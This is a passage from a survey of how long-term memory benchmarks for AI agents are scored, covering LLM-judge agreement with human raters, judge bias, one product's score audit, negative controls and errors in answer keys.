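| Study | What the judge decides | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Whether a LongMemEval answer is right | 1,300 | 97.4% |
| *EvalMem* | Whether an answer from one of three benchmarks is right | 120 | 96.7% |
| *EvalMem* | Whether storage, retrieval or use failed | 450 | 94.4% |
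| Ren and colleagues | Whether an answer about a conversation with images is right | 484 | 93.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether a LoCoMo answer is right | 3,768 | 92.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | How faithful a memory entry is to its source, from 0 to 2 | 100 | 91% |
| Yu and colleagues | How useful a memory entry is for a question, from 0 to 2 | 100 | 85% |
| Li and colleagues | Whether a reply fits the earlier conversation | Not stated | 80% and 82%, for two annotators |

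Judges agree with people most often on whether a factual answer is right. The low agreement figures from Li and colleagues are harder to interpret because they seem to cover factual answers as well as implied wishes, and the two annotators agreed with each other only 90% of the time. Jia and colleagues provide a clearer comparison. Their judge also agreed with people less often on replies that had to take the past into account than on answers to direct questions.

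Raw agreement flatters a judge when most answers are right. If a system answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. The judge in *EvalMem* reached 0.91 and the one in Ren and colleagues' study reached 0.86, so both clearly distinguish answers that should pass from those that should fail.

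Small samples make these agreement rates uncertain, though. The judge in *EvalMem* had 4 disagreements in 120 answers, so its true agreement could be anywhere from about 92% to 99%. A judge that errs on one answer in twenty would still get a perfect match on 60 answers about 5% of the time, and 60 is the number on which LongMemEval's judge had a perfect match for knowledge updates.

### Judges that are too strict or too lenient

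Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, with each benchmark's official instructions. On LongMemEval, its mistakes nearly cancelled out, with 18 verdicts too strict and 16 too lenient. On LoCoMo, 293 of its 294 mistakes were too strict. It sometimes marked an answer wrong because the answer and the key differed in form, as with "3" and "3 weddings", or because it did not match "last week" to the date in the key.

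Correcting these verdicts raised every method's LoCoMo score by between 4 and 11 points and changed some rankings. Before the correction, NanoMemory, which condenses whole sessions when a question arrives, scored 68%, and a plain search that retrieves 20 messages scored 67%. After the correction, NanoMemory scored 72% and the plain search 74%.

The Qwen model that Ren and colleagues used as a judge erred in the other direction. It was too lenient on 29 of the 484 answers and too strict on 2. Most of the lenient verdicts accepted a partly correct fact or treated a hedge as a refusal to answer. In five, the fact had changed and the judge accepted a wordy answer that people rejected.

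Ren and colleagues also applied fixed rules to 12,234 answers that should be a number, a date, a choice or a refusal. The LLM judge passed 5.4% of answers that the rules failed, and failed 1.0% that the rules passed. Three of the judge's top ten systems fell out of the top ten under the rules, and all three wrote long justifications. The rules are literal and may have rejected some acceptable answers, but a wordy system can apparently gain a few points from an LLM judge.

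For facts that change, a judge's most important errors are on answers that contain both the current value and an outdated one. Long answers of this kind were among the four disagreements in *EvalMem*. Overall agreement can hide these errors. If 5% of answers mix old and new facts, and a judge gets half of those wrong and everything else right, it still agrees with people 97.5% of the time. None of these studies reports results for a sample made up only of mixed answers, which would test this properly.

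A judge might also favour text from its own model family, a particular worry with CREEM, where ChatGPT both wrote the memories and scored them. Ren and colleagues tested their Qwen judge for this bias by comparing it with GPT-5.4-mini. Their judge was 3.0 points more lenient on answers from Qwen models and 2.7 points more lenient on the rest, a negligible difference. However, the test used short answers marked against a key, so it does not show whether CREEM's open ratings have this bias.

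### An audit of one system's score

In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) used his or her own memory product, Archivist, to examine how much a LongMemEval score depends on the judge and the answering model. For each of the benchmark's 500 questions, a fixed procedure selects up to 16 past sessions and, for about half of the questions, adds an index of the evidence. A language model then answers from this packet. Because the packets do not change, Chanhnourack could replace the answering model or repeat the judging without changing any earlier step.

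With Claude Opus answering, the GPT-4o judge passed 479 answers in one run and 475 in another. When it judged the first run's answers again, it changed three verdicts on identical text, and the total fell to 478. Chronos, a rival system, has a published score of 478, so the first run's original lead of one question was smaller than the number of verdicts that changed. A second judge, GLM-5.3, agreed with GPT-4o on 493 answers in each run but passed only 472.

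The answering model mattered far more than the judge.

| Model that answered from the same packets | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 93 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 436 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 455 |
| Kimi K3 | 465 |
| GLM-5.3 | 471 |
| Grok 4.6 | 476 and 474 |
| Claude Opus | 479 and 475 |

Nemotron did badly even on the shortest packets, so something in how it was run may have failed. The other models also differed in the tools and background instructions they received. In a separate set of runs with tools on, Grok searched the web in one session and found a public page that quoted the expected answer.

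To measure what the memory contributed, Chanhnourack gave one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, two versions of the input. It answered 454 questions correctly from at most ten sessions and 474 from the full packet with its index and instructions. With the full packet, it correctly answered 23 questions it had missed with the shorter selection and missed 3 it had answered correctly. Of the 23 gains, 18 were among the 34 questions for which the shorter selection lacked some of the evidence. The net gain of 20 is about the same as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 on identical packets. If two memory systems use different answering models, a gap of that size between their scores is therefore weak evidence of a difference between their memories.

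Changing the judge can reverse a comparison. Opus beat GPT-6.1 Sol by 479 to 474 when GPT-4o was the judge, but lost by 469 to 471 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. The reversal came from 30 questions that have no answer in the history, so the right response is to decline to answer. GPT-4o passed 27 of Opus's responses to these questions, and Sonnet passed 20. Sonnet evidently did not favour Opus, although the same company makes both.

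The wording of the judge's instructions made less difference. For questions about changed facts, LongMemEval's official instruction tells the judge to accept an answer that gives the old value along with the new one. Chanhnourack's version kept that rule but added that an answer with only part of the required information fails. The judge graded 144 saved answers three times under each wording, and the verdicts differed on one question. Both versions allow outdated details, so the test does not show how a stricter rule would change the score.

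### Negative controls

Chanhnourack ran a negative control, a test that should produce no change, by shuffling the answer key and renaming the questions. The procedure for selecting sessions gave the same output, as it should if it did not depend on either. Before every scoring run, the judge also had to mark known correct answers as correct and known wrong ones as wrong.

The most instructive control tested a second model that checked each draft answer against the evidence and could revise it. The checker repaired 3 of 12 wrong answers, so a test on failures alone would have shown a gain. But when Chanhnourack ran it on 58 answers that were already correct, it made 11 of them wrong. At that rate, it would spoil about 90 answers across the whole benchmark.

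Even this control can miss harm. A setting that made Grok reason for longer changed none of the 60 correct answers in its control, but over all 500 questions Grok scored 15 points lower with it in one run and 9 lower in the other. Chanhnourack estimates that the setting made about 3.4% of correct answers wrong. At that rate, a control of 60 answers would show no harm roughly 13% of the time.

Word-overlap scores can also mislead. On 1,540 LoCoMo questions, Chanhnourack measured a 2.0-point gain in Grok's F1 from the full packet when scoring the whole response, but no gain when scoring only the final answer line. Li and colleagues found that overlap scores depend on answer length. The scores are highest when a model's answers are about as long as the reference answers, which average five tokens, and fall when the answers are longer or shorter.

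Chanhnourack tuned Archivist on the same 500 questions used to score it, so its 479 correct answers do not predict how well it would work for new users. Other differences between published scores are often hard to see. Mastra, another memory product, advertises 94.87%, but that figure is an average across question categories. It answered 468 of the 500 questions correctly, or 93.6%. A still higher claim, 481 correct answers, comes from a version of the benchmark that includes only the sessions containing the evidence, about two per question instead of 40 to 60, so it involves almost no retrieval.

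### Mistakes in the answer key

A judge that follows its instructions perfectly can still misgrade an answer if the reference answer is wrong. Annotators employed by Yu and colleagues found errors in 19 (6%) of the 314 LoCoMo questions they used. The reference answers to these questions name the wrong person, give the wrong date or make a claim about time that the conversation does not support. An accurate system would lose up to six percentage points on them. If the rest of LoCoMo has a similar error rate, Mem0's reported 92.5% may already be close to the highest score an accurate memory system can get.

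Human annotators do not always catch errors in the answer key. In a LoCoMo conversation, Melanie says she ran a charity race "last Saturday", but the key gives the date as the Sunday before 25 May 2023. When a model answered "Saturday", Li and colleagues' two human annotators both followed the key and marked the answer wrong. The LLM judge checked the conversation and marked it right. A study that treats human verdicts as correct would count this as a mistake by the judge.

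The agreement figures depend on what the annotators could see. In *EvalMem*, they saw only the question, the reference answer and the system's answer. Their 96.7% agreement with the judge means that both compared answers with the reference answer in much the same way, but it doesn't show whether the reference answer was correct. Yu and colleagues' annotators found the 19 errors because they could consult the whole conversation.

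LongMemEval's answer key also has problems. In one case, it puts two events 15 weeks apart, although the user's dates put them 81 days apart, or less than 12 weeks. Chanhnourack lists seven other cases as debatable. One is a question about how much the user spent on workshops in the past four months. The user says in February that they paid $500 to attend a workshop, but also dates the workshop to mid-March. Opus included the fee and was marked correct, while Grok left it out and was marked wrong.

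Chanhnourack's first version of this audit claimed that the fee appeared nowhere in the evidence, but a later search found it. The audit also covered only questions that Grok had failed, so it could not detect errors in the answer key that caused wrong answers to be marked as correct.

Some disputes over the answer key are about what counts as a change. Chanhnourack found that some of the answers Grok kept getting wrong involved disagreement over whether a stated plan updates a user's location. Ana's lease in Bristol raises this question. A benchmark's author has to choose one interpretation, and a system that follows the other is marked wrong.

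### Invented users announce their changes

Researchers know the true user state in a simulated conversation because they wrote it. DynaMem-Bench, the benchmark that accompanies *EvalMem*, has ten invented users, each with five to eight changing attributes and a schedule of ten sessions. Nothing changes in the first five sessions. In the sixth, the main attribute changes, for example when the user moves to another city. The seventh introduces a consequence, such as a new commute, and for three of the users the ninth reverses the main change.

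The simulated user must also mention every new fact. A program tracks which facts are still unsaid, and if any remain near the end of a session, the user states them all in one message. This happened in 11.6% of sessions. The rule makes the comparison fair because every system receives the same facts, but real users may not tell an agent everything that has changed.

The changes in MEMLENS are even tidier. Ren and colleagues instruct a language model to write a chain of four preferences, marked in order by phrases like "used to", "later", "lately" and "now". The last preference is always the right answer, as the newest fact is in FactConsolidation. Each remark then goes into a longer session about something else, and an image often shows the item itself. This makes the facts harder to find, but their order remains clear.

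Researchers have checked whether their conversations look artificial, but these checks cover only wording. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the sessions containing evidence from the surrounding ones, and it did little better than chance. In DynaMem-Bench, replacing the model that plays the user moved average accuracy from 60.8% to 60.7%, and no memory system shifted by more than 1.1 points. Both runs used the same timetable of changes in the simulated user's life, so the comparison cannot show whether real lives would be harder to follow.

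*Locomo-Plus* suggests that systems score lower when users imply things about themselves instead of stating them openly. A language model wrote short exchanges that imply a goal, a state or a value, and people kept the ones worth remembering. The researchers then discarded pairs in which the later question resembled the earlier remark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8 on the ordinary LoCoMo questions and 26.1 on the new ones. Mem0, with GPT-4o answering, scored 57.2 and 15.8. The gap is only a rough indication of the effect, because the two sets also differ in other ways and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

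### Real histories and live users

These benchmarks use real conversations mostly as source material. Ren and colleagues fill out their histories partly with chats that real users had shared, but models wrote the sessions that contain the evidence. A language model also wrote Jia and colleagues' dialogues, drawing on real ones. *PersonaMem-v3* and *JARVIS-Bench*, where even strong 2026 models missed many implied preferences, start from real people's records.

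Real records come without a verified account of the user to check a system against. The profiles in *PersonaMem-v3* are inferred, so a system that disagrees with a profile may be more accurate than the profile, and only the user can confirm which is right.

Tests with live people have had them play a part, as the crowdworkers in the CareCall experiment did, or enter prepared conversations, as in Wu and colleagues' test of ChatGPT and Coze. Neither test followed people through real changes in their lives and then asked them whether the agent's notes were still true. Such a study would be slow and raise privacy problems, but it would capture changes that the simulations leave out, such as a leg that heals without the user mentioning it.

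### Rating consistency, judging a reply and judging a store

Asking people whether an agent seems consistent, as Bae and colleagues did, cannot replace these checks. Raters can judge only what they see and remember, and they do not see the notes. If an agent told Ana in March that she lived in Leeds and in June, after she had moved, that she lived in Bristol, a rater who did not know about the move could mistake the correct update for a contradiction. An agent that kept saying "Leeds" would seem consistent. To rate accuracy, people need the earlier conversations and the dates of any changes.

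A judge can compare a reply with a single answer key, but a memory store may hold hundreds of entries, and someone has to find the relevant ones before judging them. *EvalMem* tested its judges for storage, retrieval and use separately, on 150 questions each. The storage judge agreed with people on 94.7% of its decisions. Most of its disagreements concerned summaries that kept the answer but dropped a name or a date. For example, one grader may accept the entry "moved to Bristol" because it contains the fact, while another may reject it because it doesn't show who moved or when.

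The usefulness of a whole memory store is also hard to score. When a system writes its memory before the user asks anything, any score has to include a guess about what the user will want to know later. Yu and colleagues had a model rate memory entries, and even with the question and the correct answer, it matched people less often on usefulness (85%) than on faithfulness to the source (91%), though with 100 entries that gap could be chance.
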